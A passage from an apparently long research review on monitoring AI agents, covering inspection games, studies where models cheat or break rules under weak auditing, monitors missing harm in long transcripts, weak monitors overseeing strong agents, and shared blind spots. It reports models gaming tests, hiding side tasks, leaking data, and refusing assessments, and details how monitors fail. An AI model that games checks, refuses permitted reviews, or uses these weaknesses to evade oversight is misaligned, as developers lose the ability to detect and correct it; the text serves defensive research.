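| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The main planned test, which pooled all the models except Kimi and Gemini, showed no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison by model was exploratory, but the drops for GPT-5.6 and Kimi were large. In 35% of the runs where a model cheated, the model reasoned about whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

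The reasons a model gave for not cheating were a poor guide to how it responded to the mention of an auditor. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals to take shortcuts and never relied on fear of detection, yet it cheated less when the prompt mentioned an auditor. DeepSeek and Qwen cited deterrence more often, but mentioning an auditor barely changed their behavior. Clear instructions reduced cheating more than the auditor did. When the prompt also said that the written instructions took priority over a conflicting test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs.

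Mentioning a weak penalty can make a model break a rule more often. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. Regulations required an environmentally certified supplier, and the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the rule was firmly worded and the prompt mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. It obeyed 34% of the time when the prompt mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, and again obeyed every time when the prompt mentioned a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the same rule every time, whether the prompt mentioned no penalty or the unlikely audit and $2,400 fine.

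The drop in Gemini's compliance resembles a known effect in people, who may treat a small fine as a price. This is a problem for inspector leadership, because a developer that truthfully announced a very low sampling rate might encourage some models to take the risk. News of a real penalty could work better. Under weak enforcement and a more neutrally worded rule, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it was told that another company had been fined. Okamoto and colleagues ran only 25 trials per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

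In that experiment the fine fell on the company, so the results show how models weigh an employer's losses rather than their own. Ozer and Nti attached no penalty to the auditor's review. Neither experiment shows which losses would deter a scheming model, so a developer shouldn't count on an announced policy to deter a model without testing it on that model.

Random inspection is still useful if a model doesn't respond to penalties. In the original two-period game, inspecting in the first period with probability 1/3 gives the inspector an average score of −1/3, whether the violator calculates carefully or acts on impulse.

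#### Can one violation end the game?

In von Stengel's model, the game ends when the inspector catches a violation. This fits a developer that stops a model as soon as it detects serious misconduct. In practice the stop may be delayed, as in the OpenAI case where a flagged run continued for two and a half hours. Ferguson and Melolidakis analyse a version in which the violator is penalised for each detected offence and carries on, which may be closer to how developers treat minor misbehaviour.

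A successful violation can also end the game. The model can give one act a very large reward, but it assumes that the inspector can still inspect afterwards, which would be false if an agent disabled its monitor.

The model also assumes that an inspection always catches a violation. If it catches only half of them in the original two-period game, the average score for inspecting while the violator acts falls from +1 to 0. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability 1/2, and the value of the game falls from −1/3 to −1/2. But a developer that stores transcripts can go back to periods it skipped, which an inspector in these games can't do.

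#### Does the model know what the monitor has read?

In Dresher's game, the violator learns of each inspection as it happens. Offline monitoring needn't reveal what has been inspected, so it may work better than the game predicts.

If the violator in the original two-period game couldn't see whether the inspector had already used the inspection, the inspector could choose a period by tossing a fair coin. A violation in either period would then be equally likely to succeed or fail, and the violator's expected gain would fall from 1/3 to 0. A developer can therefore benefit from announcing its inspection odds while keeping secret which transcripts its monitors have read.

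This secrecy helps only because the violator loses something when caught. If being caught were no worse for it than complying, its expected gain would be 1/2 whether or not it could see the inspections. Ferguson and Melolidakis note that in that case both players can ignore whatever they learn during the game.

A monitor that decides at random whether to inspect each transcript, independently of the others, has no fixed stock of inspections to use up. Human review is more like Dresher's game. If a team can review 50 flags a week and takes them in order of arrival, it may have no reviews left by Wednesday. It could avoid this by holding some reviews back and choosing at random from the whole week's flags.

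## Do monitors miss more when the record is long?

In Dresher's game, an inspection always catches a violation that happens during it. An AI monitor can receive a whole transcript and still overlook the harmful part, and it usually misses more as the transcript gets longer. A developer that measures its monitor's recall on short transcripts will therefore probably overestimate its recall on long ones.

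### Dilution and length

A language model processes text using attention, a mechanism that gives each token a weight determining how much it contributes to the calculation. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose one token is evidence of harm and gets 1,000 times as much weight as each harmless token. Among 1,000 harmless tokens, it has half of the total weight, but among 100,000 it has only about 1%. Real models repeat this calculation many times and can partly correct for the effect, but the evidence can still become diluted even though the model receives all of it.

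Length can also cause errors when there is no key evidence for the extra text to dilute. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, gave models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words, and found that performance became less reliable as the input grew. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that models doing long searches tend to give premature, uncertain answers.

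Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tried to separate the two effects. They tested 15 safety classifiers (models that label a request or response as safe or unsafe), counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. They surrounded short passages with neutral Wikipedia text to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. The longest would be about 44,000 tokens.

Average recall fell by about 50 percentage points from the shortest texts to the longest. The share of harmless texts that the classifiers correctly passed fell by only about one point, so length mainly made them miss more harmful texts.

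As a control, the researchers filled texts of the same length with copies of the harmful passage, so there was no harmless content to dilute the evidence.

| What the text contains | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in neutral text | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85% | 68% |

Adding neutral text lowered recall by 51 points, while adding copies of the harmful passage lowered it by 18, which suggests that dilution caused about two-thirds of the loss with neutral text. This estimate is rough because repeating the passage gives a classifier more chances to recognise it, which may hide some of the effect of length. In the six classifiers examined internally, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of only three to five as the text became 128 times longer, so the models had corrected for much of the dilution, but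 not enough to prevent the drop in recall.

The average also conceals large differences between monitors. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, and about 40% of its outputs at the longest length didn't follow the required format. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's recall fell only from 84% to 69%.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found a similar pattern when they asked three small open models to pick out hateful, offensive or toxic sentences. Recall fell as the text grew longer and the harmful sentences became sparser. But both studies tested fairly small models on harmful language, while a monitor for AI agents has to recognise harmful actions and often runs on a much stronger model.

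### Transcripts of 800,000 tokens

The most direct evidence on agent monitors comes from *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), in which Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They note that transcripts from coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000. Their prompts resembled those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. They adjusted the wording for each model until that model wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

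All three models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity as when they appeared on their own. At those rates, a monitor that misses 2% of harmful actions in short transcripts would miss between 4% and 60% in long ones. The monitor with the largest increase isn't necessarily the worst, because a miss rate can rise 30-fold only if it starts at one in 30 or lower.

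The invented company in the first section had a recall of 90% and a 16% chance of catching a single harmful act. If its monitor missed twice as many acts in long sessions, its recall in those sessions would be 80% and the overall chance about 14%. If it missed five times as many, recall would be 50% and the chance 9%. The company wouldn't notice the difference if it tested the monitor only on short transcripts.

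Martin and Roger didn't measure the false positive rate precisely, so their comparisons of one model at different lengths are more reliable than their comparisons between models. The imprecision also makes it unclear whether recall fell partly because monitors became less likely to flag anything, harmful or not, in a long transcript. If so, a lower threshold for flagging might recover some of the lost recall.

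Longer records don't make every model less accurate. In one test in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), only two of seven models got worse as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns.

#### When an effect of length is really an effect of false alarms

Monitors can also appear to do worse on sessions that are only slightly longer. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured how promptly monitors flag harmful actions by coding agents. They counted an alert as timely if it came at the first harmful step or within the next three. Among the harmful sessions it flagged, a monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini gave a timely alert in 71% of those with 3 to 8 steps, 59% of those with 9 to 14 and 47% of those with 15 to 20.

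Twenty steps is short for a modern model. False alarms probably explain much of this decline, because only the first alert in a session counted, and a monitor that flagged a harmless step first got no credit for flagging the real harm later. A monitor with a 5% chance of flagging each harmless step will get through two such steps without a false alarm about 90% of the time, but through ten only about 60% of the time. A program in the same study that only matched text patterns, and had no attention to dilute, declined even more steeply in relative terms, from 34% to 18%.

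Felicia and colleagues also varied how much of the session the GPT-4.1 mini monitor saw at each check:

| What the monitor saw | Recall | Timely alerts among sessions flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 58% | 52% | 0.51 seconds |
| Plus 3 earlier steps | 60% | 56% | 0.62 seconds |
| Plus 5 earlier steps | 62% | 59% | 0.71 seconds |
| Plus all earlier steps | 60% | 55% | 0.85 seconds |

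Giving the monitor some history seems to help. Recall drops by only two percentage points when the monitor sees all earlier steps instead of five, and in a set of 639 harmful sessions that could easily be chance. But the developer would pay for the extra reading with no visible benefit.

### Why recall alone can mislead

A monitor can also fail on a long record by finding everything suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, to rate an agent's work on simulated bank transfers from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. Each harmful transcript had a nearly identical harmless version. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two versions almost the same average rating. Some harmless transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens scored higher than the harmful ones.

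With a fixed threshold, a monitor like this might flag more harmful transcripts than before, so its recall could look excellent. But if human reviewers can read only the 50 most suspicious cases a week, and harmful and harmless transcripts get the same scores, choosing cases by score would be no better than choosing at random.

An experiment by Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, exposes this problem. Monitors had to approve or reject an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out. The researchers paired each bad plan with a good plan that differed in a single action. Six models judged windows of one, two, three, five or eight actions. Each model's score was the share of bad plans it rejected minus the share of good plans it rejected, so a monitor that rejects everything scores zero.

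The table shows the results of three of the six models in a simulated online shop:

| Monitor | Bad plans rejected, 1 action | Bad plans rejected, 8 actions | Good plans rejected, 1 action | Good plans rejected, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 100% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.5% | 97.0% | 41.9% | 93.5% |

All six monitors scored highest with windows of one or two actions. Longer windows improved their results on bad plans but also led them to reject more good ones. The shop test had only 31 good plans, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a second test with 200 good plans showed the same pattern. In that test, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 31% of good plans when it saw one action and about 70% when it saw eight.

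The main cause in the shop was missing information rather than too much text. A monitor that judges eight planned actions at once can't see the results of the first seven, because the agent hasn't carried them out yet. When Han and colleagues supplied the results, Llama's rejections of good plans in the eight-action window fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Adding meaningless padding instead made no difference. In the second test, supplying the results removed only 38% of the increase, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest.

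This is a good reason for a blocking monitor to check one or two actions at a time. It applies much less to offline monitors, which can see what every action led to. It also doesn't cast doubt on the losses that Chen and colleagues measured. Recall alone can't show whether a monitor is better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones or just flags more of both, but they reported results for harmless texts too.

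### Remedies and their costs

#### Splitting the record

If a monitor reads a long record in pieces, the harmful part makes up a larger share of the piece that contains it than of the whole record. Chen and colleagues divided texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. When they adjusted the piece size to the length of the text, the average F1 score of six classifiers on the longest texts rose from 40 to 79 out of 100. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Classifiers that already handled long texts well gained little or nothing.

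The method used up to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading, partly because it read the whole text first and split only the texts that had passed. It also raised the average false positive rate across all lengths from 17% to 29%. The increase comes from giving the classifier more chances to be wrong, as the results for pieces of 256 words show:

| Words in the text | Pieces | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
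|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 21% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 28% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 39% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 45% |

The detection formula for repeated harmful acts also applies to false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag 7.7% of harmless transcripts split into eight pieces. The invented company would then have about 19,000 false alarms instead of 2,500. To keep the rate for whole transcripts at 1%, it would have to lower the rate per piece to about 0.13%, and the stricter threshold would lose some of the recall gained by splitting. Ordinary agent logs might also cause more false alarms than these tests did, because Chen and colleagues had removed any neutral text that a set of safety classifiers flagged as unsafe.

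Ghorbanpour and Fraser split text into single sentences and gave them to models one at a time. On one dataset, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic.

Splitting the record also removes context, which better thresholds can't restore. An agent that deletes a database may be following or disobeying an instruction from several hours earlier, and a monitor given only the deletion can't distinguish the two. The developer can repeat the original instructions in every piece, but may not know which other parts of the session matter. Harm spread over many sessions is even harder to detect.

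#### Checking repeatedly during a session

Another option is to run the monitor several times as the session grows, each time on everything so far. Unlike splitting, this preserves the earlier context. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks improved detection because the monitor could see a harmful action while it was still recent.

It can be expensive, though. If a session has *N* tokens and the monitor makes *c* evenly spaced checks, it reads a total of:

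*N × (c + 1) / 2*

If a monitor checks an 800,000-token session at eight evenly spaced points and rereads everything so far each time, it processes 3.6 million tokens, or 4.5 times as many as one complete reading. Splitting the same session into eight pieces would require only 800,000 tokens plus eight copies of the instructions. The developer can avoid some of the extra computation if the monitor can reuse its processing of text it has already read. Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

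Anthropic's 25% sampling of coding exchanges has a similar effect, because each prompt repeats earlier parts of the session. Suppose the monitor catches a harmful step 90% of the time when it is new and 45% of the time when it is old material in a later prompt. With a 25% chance of reading the step when it is new, the chance of catching it then is 22.5%. Five later exchanges, each also sampled at 25%, raise the total to about 57%. If recall didn't fall with age, the total would be 78%. These figures assume that each reading is independent. A model that has overlooked something once may well overlook it again in almost the same text, so the benefit of rereading is probably smaller.

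#### Reminders and more reasoning

Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder to look for dangerous actions after each of the agent's tool calls. This helped the monitor notice obvious dangerous actions in long transcripts, but in a separate test it didn't help with subtler ones. Reminders seem to help when a monitor overlooks harm it could recognise, but not when it has trouble recognising the harm. A thousand reminders of 50 tokens each would add only about 6% to a transcript of 800,000 tokens.

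Longer reasoning also usually improved recall. But Claude Opus 4.6 didn't use its larger reasoning allowance, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from extra reasoning in one of the tests. In *StepShield*, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before each verdict raised recall only from 62% to 64% and took 2.8 times as long. More reasoning didn't solve the problem with eight-action windows either, which makes sense if the monitor lacks the results it needs.

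#### Compressing the record

A monitor might do better with a short account of a session than with the full transcript. Yang and colleagues had one model extract the relevant facts and a second model judge only those facts. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, this raised the difference between the average ratings of harmful and harmless versions from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most types of violation.

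The method also reduced refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess one type of financial violation in at least 80% of cases at every log length, apparently because it mistook the assessment for a request to help with a crime. It refused less often when asked to extract facts from a log. However, the second model sometimes rated a violation as less serious when given a neutral list of facts, and the weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder types. The method also used separate extraction instructions for each type of violation. A developer can write these for harms it expects, but the second model may never see a fact that seems irrelevant to all of those harms.

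In a *LongGuard* experiment, shortening a long text improved detection only when the shorter version kept the harmful passage. Six classifiers' recall rose from 48% to 70% when they saw only that passage, but fell to 24% when they saw an equally short selection of random filler instead.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces that risk by giving the judge both the complete record and a compressed version, produced by a compressor trained to keep signs of danger from anywhere in the record. As the benchmark's texts grew from almost no added context to more than 8,000 words, the method's safety rate (the benchmark's main score) fell from about 79% to 76%, while the rate for a rival method that updated a written memory as it read fell from 78% to 55%. The compression improves accuracy but doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read. The compressed version consists of numbers that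 people can't read, which makes it harder for a reviewer to check why the system raised an alarm. The researchers tested the method only on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

#### Training the monitor

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, has so far produced gains that don't carry over well. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens. Training on artificial examples greatly improved its results on a very similar test but made no statistically significant difference on a more realistic one. Training on a different task, checking mock business records against a policy, helped slightly on the first test and made the model worse on the second.

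Han and colleagues had a similar result with a 14-billion-parameter model. After training on windows of one or two actions, it rejected 93.5% of good plans when shown eight. Training on all the window lengths helped at those lengths, so a developer may need examples as long and varied as its agents' real sessions. Those take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to determine which of them contain harm. Martin and Roger still think better training could reduce the problem, because their models could recognise many of the same actions in shorter transcripts.

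### Do newer models have the same problem?

None of the studies above tested the newest models on very long transcripts. The results at 800,000 tokens come from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more recent Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared only in the experiment with windows of up to eight actions.

There is some reason to expect improvement. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (November 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 full transcripts of conversations in which the researchers had planted messages that led to harmful behaviour. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 it answered, but refused the other 741.

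These results show that newer models can find relevant messages very accurately, but not how accuracy changes as a transcript grows to several hundred thousand tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 was right every time it answered, but it answered for only 71% of the harmful conversations and refused the rest. A developer that excluded refusals when calculating recall would report 100%. The developer could send the refused transcripts to another model, but they would then have to be read a second time.

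Developers could test their current monitors by placing the same test cases in transcripts of several lengths and reporting recall, false positives and refusals at each length. If most sessions are short, an overall average would hide poor results on the long ones, where the most consequential work may happen.

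## Can a weaker model reliably watch a stronger one?

Weak models are cheaper and more trustworthy monitors than strong ones, but they understand less. The evidence so far suggests that a weaker monitor can often catch a stronger agent if the agent writes down its intentions or the developer tells the monitor exactly what to check. The monitor is much less reliable when it has to recognise subtle harm from the agent's actions alone.

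### The case for each

A cheaper monitor can catch more harmful acts than a stronger one, even with much lower recall, because a developer can afford to have it read more transcripts. Suppose a developer can afford to have a strong monitor read 10% of transcripts, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful acts it reads. Its chance of catching any one act is 9%. A monitor that costs a fifth as much could read 50% of transcripts, so it would catch more acts if its recall was above 18%. But at the same false positive rate, it would raise five times as many false alarms, and its recall on the subtlest acts could easily be below 18%.

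METR tested how capability affects monitoring by giving agents one of six software tasks along with one of nine side tasks to do discreetly. It set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of innocent runs were wrongly flagged. Monitors caught more side tasks when they were more capable, and fewer when the agents were. METR compares models by their time horizon, which is roughly how long a task they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, agents tended to escape detection more often the further their time horizon exceeded the monitor's. A monitor that is good enough today could therefore become inadequate just because the developer upgrades its agents.

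Some failures had causes other than a lack of understanding. 23% of the transcripts were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and METR gave each of those a suspicion score of zero. Apart from the weakest models, monitors usually identified the unrelated behaviour but often didn't rate it as suspicious enough to flag. Clearer instructions might correct some of those ratings.

OpenAI relies mainly on its strongest models for monitoring. In the discussion of its March announcement, a member of the monitoring team agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought using the strongest monitors made sense on balance. One reason was that the main misalignment OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. A monitor with the same obsession could still do its job, because its task is to find misbehaviour. This argument would not hold for a model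 with hidden long-term goals.

OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each session. But an older model isn't always cheaper to run, and a small model trained to imitate a larger one may have the same faults.

Anthropic probably has weaker models watching stronger ones, at least for some traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the monitor that reads only outputs and Claude Opus 4.8 as the one that reads full exchanges. By then Anthropic also had an internal-only model that it considered somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. thezvi describes even the earlier step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equivalent to several releases. The choice of monitors could reflect trust, cost or the time it takes to replace them.

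### Faults that agent and monitor share

A monitor can be accurate on average and still miss most of an agent's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose an agent and its monitor each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the questions: both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A common measure of similarity compares this with how often they really agree:

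*similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

If the monitor and the agent agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, and the agent is wrong on 10%. A monitor that can't spot the mistakes it would make itself would therefore miss 55% of the agent's mistakes, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated.

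*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extended this measure and used it to compare nine AI judges with 39 models that answered difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% to the Qwen model's 41% on a multiple-choice version with known answers. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

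Those results came from exam questions and models that are now old. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge, and the correlation persisted when the researchers used each vendor's higher tier. A monitor bought from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

Models can share mistakes or be lenient without intending to collude. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes. The models were more lenient when an action appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated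 the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not produce this bias, and letting it reason longer did not consistently reduce it. A developer can avoid much of the problem by running the monitor in a separate conversation, even with the same model. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can overstate how well a model checks itself, because the bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced.

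### Twenty-two monitors compared

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) compared 12 proprietary and 10 open models on 3,010 samples. Half contained misbehaviour, each with a harmless counterpart for the same request. The samples covered answers swayed by a misleading hint, safety violations such as insecure code, and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing it properly).

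The monitors missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The monitors that balanced the two well were more often proprietary models, while open models tended to miss a lot or flag a lot of harmless work. The two Llama models, for instance, missed relatively little but had the highest false alarm rates. These differences could reflect capability, but a model's two error rates also depend on how suspicious it has to be before it flags something.

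The benchmark mostly left out models costing $10 or more per million output tokens. It therefore compares monitors that a developer could afford to run widely, but doesn't show how much better the strongest ones would be.

Specialised training might let a small model compete with larger ones. The researchers trained a monitor with 4 billion parameters on large sets of examples, none of which included specification gaming. The last column of the table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items the monitor correctly passes; guessing scores 50%.

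| Training | Insecure code missed | Gaming in code missed | Harmless code in the gaming test wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 49% | 35% | 58% |
| Safety violations in code | 0% | 86% | 6% | 54% |
| All the training examples | 0% | 70% | 7% | 62% |

Training solved the problem it targeted. On gaming, both trained monitors missed more cases than the original, but they also raised far fewer false alarms, partly because they had become less likely to flag anything. The monitor trained on all the examples had slightly better balanced accuracy than the original. All three monitors were still close to guessing on the kind of misbehaviour that the training left out.

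### A limit that no monitor can beat

If the transcript contains no evidence of the harm, a strong monitor does no better than a weak one. *The Oversight Gap*, by Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University, studies a case in which an assistant serves several customers and one of them asks for the delivery address on their account. If the assistant replies with another customer's address, it has leaked private data, but the transcript looks the same as if the address were correct.

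Xu applied a classical bound to any monitor that reads a single transcript:

*balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV*

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how well the transcripts alone can separate harmful cases from harmless ones. It is 0 if every transcript is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no transcript could occur in both. The bound holds because balanced accuracy equals ½ + ½ × (recall − false positive rate), and TV is the largest value that difference can take under any flagging rule.

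Suppose customers ask for an address, and half the leaks are obvious because the assistant gives a blood type instead. The other half are plausible addresses. The best possible monitor catches every obvious leak and flags nothing else. Its recall is 50% and it raises no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. TV is 0.5, so the bound is also 75%. Flagging some plausible addresses too wouldn't help, because the monitor would flag correct ones just as often.

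#### Monitors fell far short of the limit

Xu tested nine models. When leaks were impossible to distinguish from correct replies, all nine scored about 50%, the best possible score. When every leak was obvious, a 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the reply was a known value for the requested field. The models averaged 60.9% on the same test, and the best reached only 70%.

Xu found no clear link between a model's capability and its score (the correlation was 0.15), but with only nine models, the test could have detected only a strong one. The models, which included Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind the current best. Several gave almost the same verdict every time, which puts their balanced accuracy near 50% regardless of their capability. METR set thresholds that gave every monitor the same false positive rate, which may be one reason capability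 mattered more in its test.

Under the original instructions, the monitor judged only whether the session was safe to release. Xu added a rule that it also check whether the value was the right kind for the requested field. Across seven models, average balanced accuracy on the obvious leaks rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. The rule made no real difference when the leaks were undetectable, as the bound requires. Capability may explain some of the remaining 16 points. Still, a developer with a weak monitor should probably try better instructions before paying for a stronger model, at least for harms the developer can describe in advance.

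#### Adding a second run

Better instructions can't supply missing evidence, but a second run can. The developer repeats the request after changing only the other customers' data. If the assistant's answer changes, it must have depended on that data. The table shows average balanced accuracy when a single exchange contained no evidence of the leak:

| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
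|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The exchange and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The exchange and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors needed both the evidence and a rule for using it. In the top right cell, they had to imagine the second run, and the value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. When Xu let monitors answer that they couldn't verify a case, they gave that answer only 12.6% of the time, although it was always correct.

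A second run also doubles the agent's work, and the developer has to decide what to compare. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but wrongly flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions because wording and incidental details varied between runs.

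The method may help with some questions about scheming, such as whether an agent is deliberately underperforming, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Xu did not test this, and an agent that recognised the second run as a check could behave well in both runs. The method was less consistent at detecting sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with whatever the user believes. It averaged 83.9%, but results for individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

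Strong AI reviewers can also miss flaws, as Xu's own work shows. Two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of the test. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the leak. Both reviewers had missed this flaw, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

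### What should the monitor see?

A weaker monitor has a much easier job if it can read the agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a more advanced reasoning model that was learning to complete coding tasks. The model sometimes cheated on the tests that checked its code. GPT-4o caught far more of this cheating when it saw the model's reasoning as well as its actions, because the model often stated its plan. Understanding a stated plan to cheat takes much less ability than finding a deliberate flaw in 10,000 lines of code.

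How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning depends on the agent. In METR's corrected figures, access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%, but access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's raised it only from 72% to 78%. The monitors saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and they already caught Claude more often without any reasoning. Reasoning can also leave out what drove a decision. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train models whose reasoning is more useful to monitors. The training doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade.

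However, monitors can do worse with more information. Researchers compared monitors in simulated personal-assistant, software and machine-learning work. In seven of eight combinations of monitor and setting, the monitor did better with part of the record of reasoning and actions than with all of it. Monitors that saw only the actions never did best and did worst in five of the eight, so seeing some of the reasoning helped. Agents often described their unauthorised task so openly that the monitor assumed the user had asked for it. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's monitor similarly did better once the agent's reasoning was removed.

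The method that helped with long transcripts, having a second model judge extracted passages, can also reduce this problem. In this version, the judge was also given the agent's original task. On the software tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, this caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method at a 1% false positive rate. Using a stronger model only as the judge improved the results further at modest cost, because the judge reads little. But in the personal-assistant setting, the extracting model often found an innocent explanation for the harmful passages and left them out.

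Letting the monitor reason for longer has mixed results. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a small Qwen model designed to reason before answering missed much less than the ordinary version, but two comparable DeepSeek models missed about the same amount. In the simulated machine-learning work, spending more on the monitor soon brought steeply diminishing returns.

### Tests without an adaptive opponent

None of the monitor comparisons above included an adaptive opponent, meaning one that changes its behaviour to get past a particular monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* uses fixed samples, the leaks in *The Oversight Gap* were random, and METR neither trained its agents for the test nor prompted them to conceal their reasoning. METR found that only a small minority of runs involved an interesting strategy for hiding the side task.

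*Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control* found that refined attacks lower even a strong monitor's score and that weaker monitors catch far fewer of these attacks.

A poor result against an opponent that isn't trying to hide is therefore more informative than a good one. A developer has little reason to expect a monitor that misses half of such cases to do better against a capable adversary, but one that catches 95% could still have much lower recall against that adversary. Monitors could also rank differently, since the one that best recognises careless misbehaviour may not be the hardest to fool. GovAI's request that synthetic attacks resemble real ones matters most here.

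Xu's bound still applies, but an adversary can lower it for strong and weak monitors alike by making harmful transcripts more closely resemble harmless ones, which reduces TV. A developer can raise the bound again by giving the monitor evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as a second run or an independent log of what changed on the system.

Developers can also create an adaptive opponent by accident. When OpenAI penalised a model during training for reasoning that a monitor flagged, the model cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI recommends against strongly penalising a model's reasoning in this way, because the developer could lose the evidence that makes a weaker monitor useful.

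## How should the budget be split between cheap checks, costly checks and people?

A developer can combine a weak, cheap monitor with a stronger, costlier one in a cascade. The cheap monitor screens everything and selects what the costlier one will check, and people review only what the costlier one flags.

### Two checks in a row

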